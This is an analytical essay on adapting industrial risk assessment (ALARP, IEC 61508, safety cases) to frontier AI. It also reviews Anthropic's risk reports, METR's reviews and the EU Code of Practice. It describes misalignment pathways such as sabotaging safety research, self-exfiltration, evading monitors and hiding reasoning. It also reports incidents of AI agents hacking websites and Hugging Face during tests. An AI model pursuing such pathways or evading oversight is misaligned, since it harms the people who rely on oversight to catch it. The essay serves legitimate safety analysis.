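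The calculation fails for the worst imaginable accidents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which discusses how developers could argue that a frontier model is safe, notes that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe would make the severity appear infinite. It suggests that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer may still release a model once the cost of further precautions is grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove. But a tiny chance of an infinite loss is still an infinite expected loss, and no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing it. The developer would have to either give the catastrophe a finite value or meet the ALARP duty some other way.

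### Good practice as proof

In the great majority of cases, HSE's inspectors don't need a calculation because they compare a company's precautions with good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as the standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when a company applies them appropriately. These include HSE's own codes, other government guidance and the publications of standards bodies such as ISO. A well-defined practice that a whole industry follows can qualify even if it is unwritten. HSE's approved codes carry special weight because a court will find a company that ignored one at fault unless the company can show that it complied with the law in another way.

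A company can follow good practice instead of weighing risk against cost at each site, because HSE considers the risks, costs and technical feasibility for the whole industry when it recognises a standard. For example, a builder who follows the British standard for tower cranes does not have to estimate how often cranes collapse.

The standard still draws on failure data. After several fatal crane accidents, some with more than one death, HSE investigated, ran experiments on the mechanical failures and worked with the industry to revise the standard. A builder can do without a failure rate partly because other people have studied the failures.

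HSE can also write guidance earlier in a technology's life. In June 2026, HSE and the government's Regulatory Innovation Office launched a project to write the first joint guidance with industry on collaborative robots, which work alongside people. Being struck or crushed by a machine is a familiar hazard, so the guidance can draw on decades of experience with other equipment. Guidance on a model that gives dangerous advice would have much less experience to draw on.

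Where a single event could harm many people and existing good practice standards don't fully cover the situation, HSE expects the company to apply those standards as far as they go, look for other ways to reduce the risk, and adopt any that are reasonably practicable. HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure. An AI developer under this regime could not justify a missing safeguard by citing a forecast that misuse is unlikely.

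HSE (2025) is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

### When offshore engineers calculate

North Sea oil companies have a more explicit scheme for deciding when a calculation is worth doing. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) distinguishes three types of decision, which lie on a continuum. The AI examples below are illustrations added to the guidance's scheme.

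| Type | Typical signs | Basis for the decision | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Familiar activity, well-understood risk | Mainly good practice | A standard guard around an AI-controlled machine |
| B | Unusual activity, some uncertainty, more than one accepted method | Good practice and risk assessment | Driverless taxis in a new city |
| C | Unproven technology, no consensus among experts | Good practice, risk assessment and precaution | A model with new abilities in virology |

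In one of the guidance's type B examples, an operator had to decide whether to fit a pipeline from a new well to an existing platform with a seabed valve that would cut off the flow if the pipe broke. Some North Sea companies fitted such valves to short pipelines and others did not, so the operator could not rely on good practice to decide. The pipeline would raise a worker's yearly risk of death from 30 to 34 in 100,000. Analysts combined the failure record of similar pipes with a calculation of how far flames would reach, then compared costs and benefits and found that the valve was reasonably practicable.

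AI developers also disagree about which safeguards they need, but they can't settle the question in this way because they have neither a failure record nor an equivalent of the flame calculation. A decision to release a model with dangerous new abilities has almost every sign of a type C decision. The guidance still calls for a detailed risk assessment in such cases, but with cautious assumptions in place of uncertain numbers. A company may then have to adopt a measure whose cost looks grossly disproportionate, because it can't show with enough certainty that omitting the measure would be acceptable.

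Analysts taking a precautionary approach should consider the worst accident that could really happen, but leave out hypothetical hazards with no evidence behind them. HSE invokes the precautionary principle only if evidence or a "plausible causal hypothesis" gives good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, and if the uncertainty is too great for a normal assessment. An AI-assisted epidemic probably meets this test, since researchers can describe the steps involved and have tried some of them in laboratories. People disagree much more about whether an AI model could escape human control. A committee may find it easier to judge whether a danger is plausible than to agree on its probability. But it can't work out from plausibility alone how much more to spend on a danger with a 1% chance than on one with a chance of 1 in a million.

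### Barriers and graded software

Oil & Gas UK points out that if engineers can build a platform to withstand the largest possible explosion, they don't need to know how often explosions happen. French and German regulators have traditionally relied more on this kind of reasoning than British ones. German law requires operators of hazardous plants to use the state of the art in safety technology, meaning advanced methods that have proved suitable in practice. It sets no general limit on calculated risk. French regulators long planned around severe accidents and the barriers against them, and added probability classes after the 2001 explosion at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse.

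Barriers are easier to count than to compare. In ASSURANCE, the team that counted them disagreed with all the others about how likely a truck's tank was to rupture. Comparing barriers would also be hard for AI. A developer might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter the answers, check who its customers are and monitor their accounts. These four barriers may not be independent, because a cleverly worded request that gets past the training may get past the filter as well. Two walls around a chemical tank are less likely to share such a weakness.

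A rough order of preference can help when nobody knows how well each barrier works. Oil & Gas UK puts eliminating a hazard first, followed by preventing accidents, detecting and controlling them, limiting their consequences, and evacuating people. For AI, removing dangerous material from the training data comes closest to elimination. Training the model to refuse is prevention, account monitoring is detection, and vaccines or software fixes limit the consequences. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts safeguards in much the same order, from the data to the model, the surrounding system, and then the wider world.

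If regulators require the state of the art, someone has to define it. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) objected that, under the European Commission's plan to have risks from high-risk AI systems reduced "as far as possible", a vaguely defined state of the art would in practice determine how much risk society had to bear. It suggested ALARP as a compromise between the Commission's wording and the European Parliament's "as far as technically feasible". Read literally, both phrases could require a safeguard however much it cost, whereas ALARP at least provides a test for when a safeguard is too expensive. But using good practice to decide what is ALARP is open to a similar objection if the industry writes the standards and the regulator simply accepts them.

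Software engineers have worked without failure rates for decades. Engineers can estimate how fast a pump wears out from other pumps, but a program fails because of a fault that was in its design from the start. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, engineers therefore calculate how often the hardware will fail, but for the software they follow development methods that become more rigorous across four "safety integrity levels".

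The choice of level still depends on a risk figure. Suppose pressure in a vessel becomes dangerous once in 100 years, and the company will accept an explosion no more than once in 50,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail at most once in 500 demands. That puts it at level 2, which covers failure probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The programmers use the standard's methods for level 2, and they generally don't have to measure the software's failure rate to comply. The link between the methods and the failure rate rests largely on engineering judgement.

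Many AI developers have adopted capability thresholds, which are similar to the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability. Under IEC 61508, engineers determine the safety integrity level by first working out how much the risk has to fall. But capability thresholds are based on what the model can do, and nobody calculates how much protection that ability requires.

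The methods are also hard to transfer to AI. Programmers can trace a safety requirement to particular lines of code and review them, but a trained neural network has no such lines. For every safety integrity level except the lowest, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults.

### Does AI have good practice yet?

If a regulator applied the British duty to the release of AI models, the outcome would depend largely on whether good practice exists. The leading developers' own safeguards would not be enough to establish it, because HSE tells its inspectors that a high standard isn't ALARP just because a few employers have adopted it, and not to enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI. Most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and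 deal with narrower systems, and some newer safety practices conflict with established risk management. Most organisations do not even list the ways people might misuse their systems.

HSE expects good practice to change as technology and knowledge do, so rapid change is less of an obstacle than it seems. A new plant has to meet the current standard, and an old one has to be brought up to it as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI developer could apply the same rule to old models fairly easily, since adding a filter to an online service is much cheaper than rebuilding a chemical works. However, the developer can't change copies of a model that outsiders have already downloaded.

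There is also more agreement on good practice than the differences between developers suggest. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems that lack a scientific consensus from those where people agree on what to do but fail to do it. The second group implies that AI has at least some good practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) goes further, arguing under American law that frontier developers should be able to follow most or all of the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, because they speak openly about the dangers of AI and can afford precautions. This includes documenting their decisions about risk. Many developers appear not to follow one of the framework's recommended actions, and the paper concludes that they may already be in breach of their duty of care, unless they have unpublished policies. On this view, a written standard can count as good practice even when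 much of the industry doesn't follow it.

AI probably has good practice for procedures but not for results. A regulator could reasonably expect a developer to test a model before release, record why it judged the risk acceptable, protect the model from theft and investigate serious incidents. But the regulator has no accepted standard yet for how many dangerous requests a filter must block. HSE describes benchmarks for AI as still developing and plans new guidance in 2026/27. Its remit is workplaces and the machinery used in them, so this guidance is unlikely to cover when a company may release a general-purpose model to the public.

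Without an accepted standard, it is also unclear when a developer may withdraw a safeguard. HSE lets companies relax strict standards they set for themselves, provided they still meet the accepted one. Oil & Gas UK is stricter about equipment that has broken down. A company can't argue that replacing it would cost too much, because having installed it makes repair or replacement good practice. Offshore engineers call this argument "reverse ALARP". Since AI developers have no accepted standard to meet, the stricter rule seems safer for them, though it might make them reluctant to try new safeguards.

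### Comparing safeguards and knowing when to stop

A developer can compare safeguards without knowing the absolute risk. HSE lets a company depart from good practice if its own method is at least as effective, which the company can show using only the relative risk. In the earlier example of chatbots and self-harm, the estimated share of undesirable replies fell from 60% to 8%, a reduction of 87%. This reduction is valuable whether such replies lead to ten deaths a year or a thousand. If another safeguard achieved the same reduction at half the cost, the developer should choose it.

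Relative risk can be misleading when people are trying to get past the safeguard. A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests may remove much less than 99% of the risk, because attackers can keep trying. The developer needs to compare how many attackers succeed with and without the filter, which is harder to measure than how many requests it blocks.

The comparison also doesn't show when a developer has done enough. HSE says ALARP requires neither every possible precaution nor zero risk, so the duty is supposed to have a stopping point. HSE also suggests an upper limit for a member of the public, a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year, and no argument about costs can justify a greater risk. Oil & Gas UK adds that the estimated risk must be below the limit by much more than the estimate's uncertainty. A developer without a risk figure can't show that it meets this requirement, however well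 its safeguards compare with those of its rivals.

Suppose a developer's filter removes 60% of the risk its model adds, and a filter that removes 80% would cost an extra £3 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer can refuse the better filter only if removing the extra 20% of the risk is worth less than £300,000 a year, or about 0.13 deaths. To justify refusing, the risk the model would add without a filter must therefore be below 0.66 expected deaths a year. If the danger is an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the unfiltered model must add less than a 1-in-150,000 chance of one each year.

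Forecasts can settle that case even though they vary widely. The middle half of the forecasters who studied the Active Site laboratory trial put the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak between 0.005% and 1%. If one AI model accounted for a fifth of that risk, it would add between 0.001% and 0.2%. Both ends of that range are above 1 in 150,000 (about 0.0007%), so the developer should buy the better filter.

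Now suppose the same improvement costs £300 million a year, perhaps because the developer would have to withhold the model from most of its customers. The developer can refuse to make the improvement if the model adds less than about 0.07% a year. Forecasts at the low end of the range would justify refusing, and those at the high end would not.

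## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from its own models in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating in February 2026. In August it raised the rating to "low" for a group of models that included Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an unreleased model that only Anthropic's staff use.

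Anthropic defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) presents the argument for the August rating and covers the models that existed on 15 July. The argument has the same structure as a risk calculation for a plant, but it uses words instead of numbers.

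### From eight pathways to one rating

Anthropic lists eight ways a model with a lot of access inside a powerful organisation could use that access to make a later catastrophe more likely. The model could deliberately do poor safety research, either generally or on selected projects. It could plant flaws in code or training data to help later models, copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside Anthropic without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in governments.

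The risk is the total expected harm from misaligned computations, minus whatever Anthropic prevents. Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds it already has reason to think exist, unknown kinds that would affect the model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs ("pervasive"), and unknown kinds that appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss ("context-dependent"). For each, it multiplies three factors:

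expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm not prevented

| Misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

Most of these ratings depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them deliberately evade Anthropic's oversight checks. In Anthropic's tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. Anthropic can therefore treat the absence of observed plotting as evidence that there is little plotting, which it could not do if the models were able to hide it.

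Some of the evidence about the models' tendencies comes from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic trained in similar ways. It found no severe, pervasive misalignment in those models. When its researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave, the misbehaviour was easy to see. Anthropic has seen current models misbehave too, but it interprets this as excessive effort to complete a task rather than pursuit of a hidden goal.

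The case for the safeguards is that a model would have to try many times to do serious damage, that many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors activity, and that staff would notice at least one and act on it. If staff had an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, they would miss all ten attempts only 11% of the time, as in the earlier example of a ten-member terrorist plot. But if the monitoring misses every attempt of that type for the same reason, ten attempts are no easier to catch than one. Anthropic argues separately about irreversible harm, because catching the second attempt is little help if the first did permanent damage.

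From all this, Anthropic concludes that the risk along the eight pathways is very low, then raises the rating to "low" because of increased uncertainty. The adjustment is sensible but hard to reconcile with Anthropic's definition of risk as an expected value, which already includes the chance that the analyst is wrong. If that chance is large enough to change the rating, the expected harm was not very low to begin with. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the total also had to be at least "low" because it includes a separate risk, that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model, which Anthropic rates as low by itself.

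### How much "low" can cover

Two people can follow Anthropic's argument faithfully and end up with very different risks. Suppose a strict reader and a lenient one give these meanings to its words:

| Rating | Strict reader | Lenient reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 0.1% | 2% |
| Low | 1% | 10% |
| Somewhat low | 10% | 30% |
| High | 100% | 100% |

Let the harm be the chance of a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and assume the worst, 100%, where Anthropic gives no rating. The strict reader gets

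(1 × 0.01 × 0.01) + (0.001 × 1 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.03%

and the lenient reader gets

(1 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 1 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 2.6%

which is almost 90 times as high. Neither reader has misunderstood anything.

Ratings are also hard to compare over time when the scope of the threat changes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the change from "very low" in February to "low" in August as an increase in Anthropic's estimate. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called this threat "sabotage", and the company's report on Opus 4.6 included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among its possible causes. The August version leaves out honest mistakes. A higher rating for a narrower threat suggests that the like-for-like increase was, if anything, larger than the change from "very low" to "low".

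Mowshowitz thinks the narrower definition misses the kind of harm that had just occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in might count as intentional, but much of the damage, including some to OpenAI's training process, was a side effect of the agents trying to do something else. Anthropic also claims its eight pathways are sufficient, largely because it thought hard and found no others. Kaplan and Garrick would have added a ninth category for all other pathways, with its own probability.

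### What METR agreed with

METR, which evaluates AI models, published its review of the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

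Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

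How long the rating stays valid depends on the reason for the agreement. Good safeguards might still work on next year's model, but if a model is safe because it lacks some ability, a successor that gains that ability needs a new assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The three months between the cut-off date of Anthropic's risk report and METR's review therefore brought about as much progress as six months at the old pace.

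METR's earlier reviews were similar. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that models up to Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had considered only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field.

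METR reached the same rating largely on other grounds, so these agreements are better read as second opinions than as confirmations of Anthropic's reasoning. Some of those grounds, such as weeks of uneventful public use, are unavailable for Model 2 because Anthropic never releases it.

### Could a reviewer show the rating wrong?

Events are unlikely to show whether Anthropic was right to call a risk low, since a quiet period is weak evidence about a rare catastrophe. If a catastrophe does happen, Anthropic can reply that unlikely events sometimes occur. More broadly, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence instead of auditing the companies' conclusions.

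Reviewers are better able to check the premises. METR could show that a missing survey answer was not a "no". Reviewers can also check claims about monitoring, and some facts already count against those claims. Mowshowitz notes that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This happened during testing rather than ordinary internal work, so it doesn't directly refute the argument about repeated attempts. But that argument assumes that Anthropic would notice, and here it took a long time to do so.

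The August report also disclosed a lapse in a different kind of safeguard. According to The Next Web, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outsiders know about the lapse because Anthropic reported it, and companies have less reason to disclose lapses if they expect to be punished for it.

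A reviewer could go further by having staff harmlessly imitate misbehaviour and counting how often the monitoring catches it. This would produce a measured detection rate from a known number of trials, though staged misbehaviour may be easier to spot than real misbehaviour. Anthropic already evaluates its automated monitoring.

Outsiders still need to see the evidence behind a review. METR had much greater access for its October assessment of research speed than for its review of the misalignment argument, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers can see what METR concluded but can't check most of its reasons. Cotra argues that publishing the evidence would also let other scientists judge the evaluators, so that a company couldn't just hire a friendly one.

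It is also unclear what a worse rating would oblige Anthropic to do. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a charge from the critic Nathan Calvin that the current version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned the company's commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. There may be good reasons for the change, but it means readers can't tell from the policy how much risk Anthropic would consider too much.

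### Safety cases and the chance that the argument is wrong

Anthropic's report resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The author starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with tests or analysis. British regulators require safety cases for offshore platforms. For AI, the usual arguments are that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model would not try to cause it. Anthropic uses all three arguments, and METR was persuaded mainly by the first.

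A safety case can fail because the people writing it already believe its conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the engineers who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. Weeks of uneventful public use of an AI model are much weaker evidence of safety than those 30 years of flight.

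One way to attach a probability to a safety case is to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. If an argument needs eight claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 66%. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that a model was unable to assist serious cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but the attempt helped them improve the argument. They also proposed using language models as a panel of simulated experts to estimate confidence in the individual claims. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but as with SaferAI's simulated experts, reproducible estimates can still be wrong.

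A false claim doesn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe, so the analyst also needs to estimate the risk if the argument fails. In Anthropic's case, the claim about covert capabilities deserves the most attention, because the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail with it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the claim is true, in which case the risk is the strict reader's 0.03%, and that the risk is 5% if it is false. These figures are invented. The overall risk is

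0.9 × 0.03% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.53%

and about 95% of it comes from the possibility that the claim is false. Anthropic could halve the risk in the case where its argument holds and barely change the total. Better tests of what models can hide would be worth much more.

An analyst who can't estimate the risk of catastrophe if the argument is wrong can assume the worst, that catastrophe would be certain. The estimate of overall risk is then at least as large as the probability that the argument is wrong. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 this way, the analyst would have to be more than 99.9% sure of the argument. Hardly anyone could justify that much confidence in a 186-page chain of reasoning about a new kind of mind.

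### Numbers for loss of control

Other researchers have tried to assess loss of control with methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, guide an assessor through a model's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, then through the ways each could lead to harm in society. The assessor gives each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and records the evidence and assumptions. A software tool combines the results into a report card.

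When the evidence is thin, bands show the uncertainty better than a single figure does. They are also more specific than "low", so critics can dispute their numbers. But bands don't improve the evidence, and the uncertainty grows when the assessor multiplies them, as in SaferAI's models.

A 2026 study instead analysed loss of control with a bow-tie, a diagram that engineers use for industrial accidents. The accident goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst then adds barriers on both sides to prevent the accident or limit the damage. Like SaferAI's cyber estimates, the study's output depends on expert guesses.

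In an invented example, experts put the yearly chance that people lose control of an AI system at 1%, and three barriers must all fail before this leads to a catastrophe. If each barrier has a 20% chance of failing, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.2³, or 0.008%. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.125%, about 16 times as high. An engineer can estimate how often a fire door fails by testing it. Drills can provide some evidence about a barrier such as "staff notice and shut the system down", but a capable model might behave differently in a drill, especially if it recognises the test.

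The diagram is useful even if nobody believes the total. The experts have to state which barriers they are relying on, and writing the barriers down makes it easier to notice when two of them depend on the same monitoring system.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Developers usually avoid these estimates by tying their safeguards to what a model can do. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares such capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a given amount of harm. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

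Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, because people ultimately care about harm, but risk is much harder to estimate reliably. They therefore recommend setting risk thresholds first, using them to help choose capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

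Suppose a regulator will accept a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and experts estimate that a model with a certain ability would create a 1-in-1,000 chance without safeguards. The safeguards then have to remove nine-tenths of the risk. Engineers do this calculation under IEC 61508, but AI developers generally skip it. If the experts are wrong by a factor of ten, the safeguards will be far too weak or unnecessary. But the experts would at least have made their estimate before anyone was waiting to release a particular model.

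The leading developers have mostly adopted only the second half of the compromise. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". A High model needs safeguards before release that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model needs them during development too. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It gives no figure for the probability, so "sufficiently", like Anthropic's "low", has no numerical threshold.

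Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without mitigations might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extends this review to large internal deployments. This is sensible because some models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, are never released to the public.

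Capability thresholds, such as a rate of progress, are easier to check than risk ratings such as "low", but people can still disagree about whether they have been met. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also thought the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Five days after the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

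A developer can also change the threshold. The August report announced new wording for Anthropic's thresholds on automated research and on novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz found the first change acceptable but worried that the second covered only a model's ability to replace scarce human experts and left out other routes to a weapon. He expects developers to move a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. This will sometimes be justified, since a threshold written in 2024 may turn out to measure the wrong thing, but the company making the change also benefits from it.

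A risk threshold would be hardest to apply to misalignment, but it would also add the most information there. If the limit were a 0.1% chance that a group of models causes a catastrophe, the strict reader of Anthropic's ratings would find its July models comfortably within the limit, and the lenient reader would find them over it by a factor of 26. Anthropic would have to say which reading was more accurate, and METR could then dispute a specific number.

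## What the EU Code of Practice asks developers to estimate

A developer can follow the EU's official code of practice while rating the risk of catastrophe with a word such as "low" rather than a number. The EU's 2024 AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. It requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which come from a model's most advanced capabilities and could affect the EU market on a large scale. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act.

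The code's Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the official English text and a statement by the drafters, who assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

### Probability and severity, in any format

Every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks. For each risk, it writes scenarios, then models the risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The glossary defines risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" to harm, so a signatory could probably do it with a diagram and no numbers.

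The next step is Measure 3.4, under which signatories must "estimate the probability and severity of harm". In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the modelling fills in the scenario column of the risk table and the estimate fills in the other two. But the estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and the measure includes examples:

| Format | Example in the code |
| --- | --- |
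| Qualitative score | "moderate" or "critical" |
| Qualitative matrix | "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high" |
| Quantitative matrix | "X-Y%" x "X-Y EUR damage" |

A score of "moderate" could mean a likely small harm or an unlikely disaster, which is the confusion Kaplan and Garrick wanted to avoid. The qualitative matrix distinguishes the two but doesn't quantify them. If a developer using the quantitative matrix entered a yearly probability of 0.1% to 1% and damage of €1 billion to €10 billion, the expected damage would be between €1 million and €100 million a year. That range is wide, but a critic could dispute either end.

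Signatories must also use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for the estimate, and the glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. This is stricter than HSE's idea of good practice, which a few leading employers can't set by themselves. The code itself offers one-word scores as examples, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, would have trouble arguing that a one-word estimate of cyber risk stopped being state of the art when SaferAI published its numerical models.

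The code has stricter requirements for the evidence behind the estimate. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must include the risk estimates, the assumptions about how people will use the model, all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official could therefore check much of the reasoning behind an estimate of "moderate". Signatories publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so outsiders could check less.

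### Capability tiers and an unspecified margin

A signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable using tiers that it defines itself. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. A signatory can use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four risks that everyone must assess. Tiers can also include risk estimates, but these are optional even for those four risks.

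The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which discusses the measure alongside several companies' frameworks, summarises it as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". This makes the measure sound stricter than it is, because signatories only have to make their risk tiers measurable, and a tier can be defined entirely by capabilities.

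OpenAI, a signatory, wrote its tiers this way in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. In biology and chemistry, a model is "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. Neither tier includes a number of deaths or a probability. OpenAI's separate definition of severe harm includes figures, but the company doesn't estimate how likely such harm becomes at each tier. "Critical" is the top tier, so if a model reached it, OpenAI would need to write a higher one to satisfy Measure 4.1.

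Signatories must include a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" when they apply their tiers. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, capabilities the tests did not draw out, and people getting around the safeguards. Signatories must also consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is poor, as the forecasts of AI's virology scores showed.

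The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and a margin measured in units of capability is hard to interpret. If a developer's tier begins when a model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer acts at 40% to be safe, nobody can say whether those ten percentage points correspond to a tenfold difference in risk or almost none.

If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess it again before proceeding. The signatory must "take into account" its estimates of probability and severity when it decides, but no rule connects a particular estimate to a particular decision. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Such a list would be useful in a case like Anthropic's, where METR accepted the rating mainly because the models' abilities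 were limited.

Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Unlike an estimate of catastrophic risk, this one may be testable within months, and the AI Office could use the results to learn which developers forecast capabilities well.

### The Oxford meeting on risk tiers

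Experts who met at Oxford while the code was still a draft preferred nearly the opposite order. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had invited them from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss what makes good risk tiers. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend basing tiers on the probability and severity of harm wherever analysts can estimate them, on scenarios where they can't, and on capabilities only if scenarios also fail. Several of them work at SaferAI, so their preference isn't surprising.

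In their example of a numerical tier, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one are both acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5% respectively are both unacceptable. They consider cybersecurity the best place to start because it has an established baseline and an incident reporting system, and because AI will probably cause minor damage to weak systems before it causes major damage to strong ones. SaferAI's later work suggests that they were too optimistic about the baseline, since the researchers had to guess how many attacks criminals attempt.

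In a scenario-based scheme, the top tier would be a harmful scenario that has fully occurred, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. This could work for cybercrime, where small losses can be an early sign of larger ones. It is much less suitable for an epidemic, because once part of the scenario has happened, it may be too late to prevent the rest.

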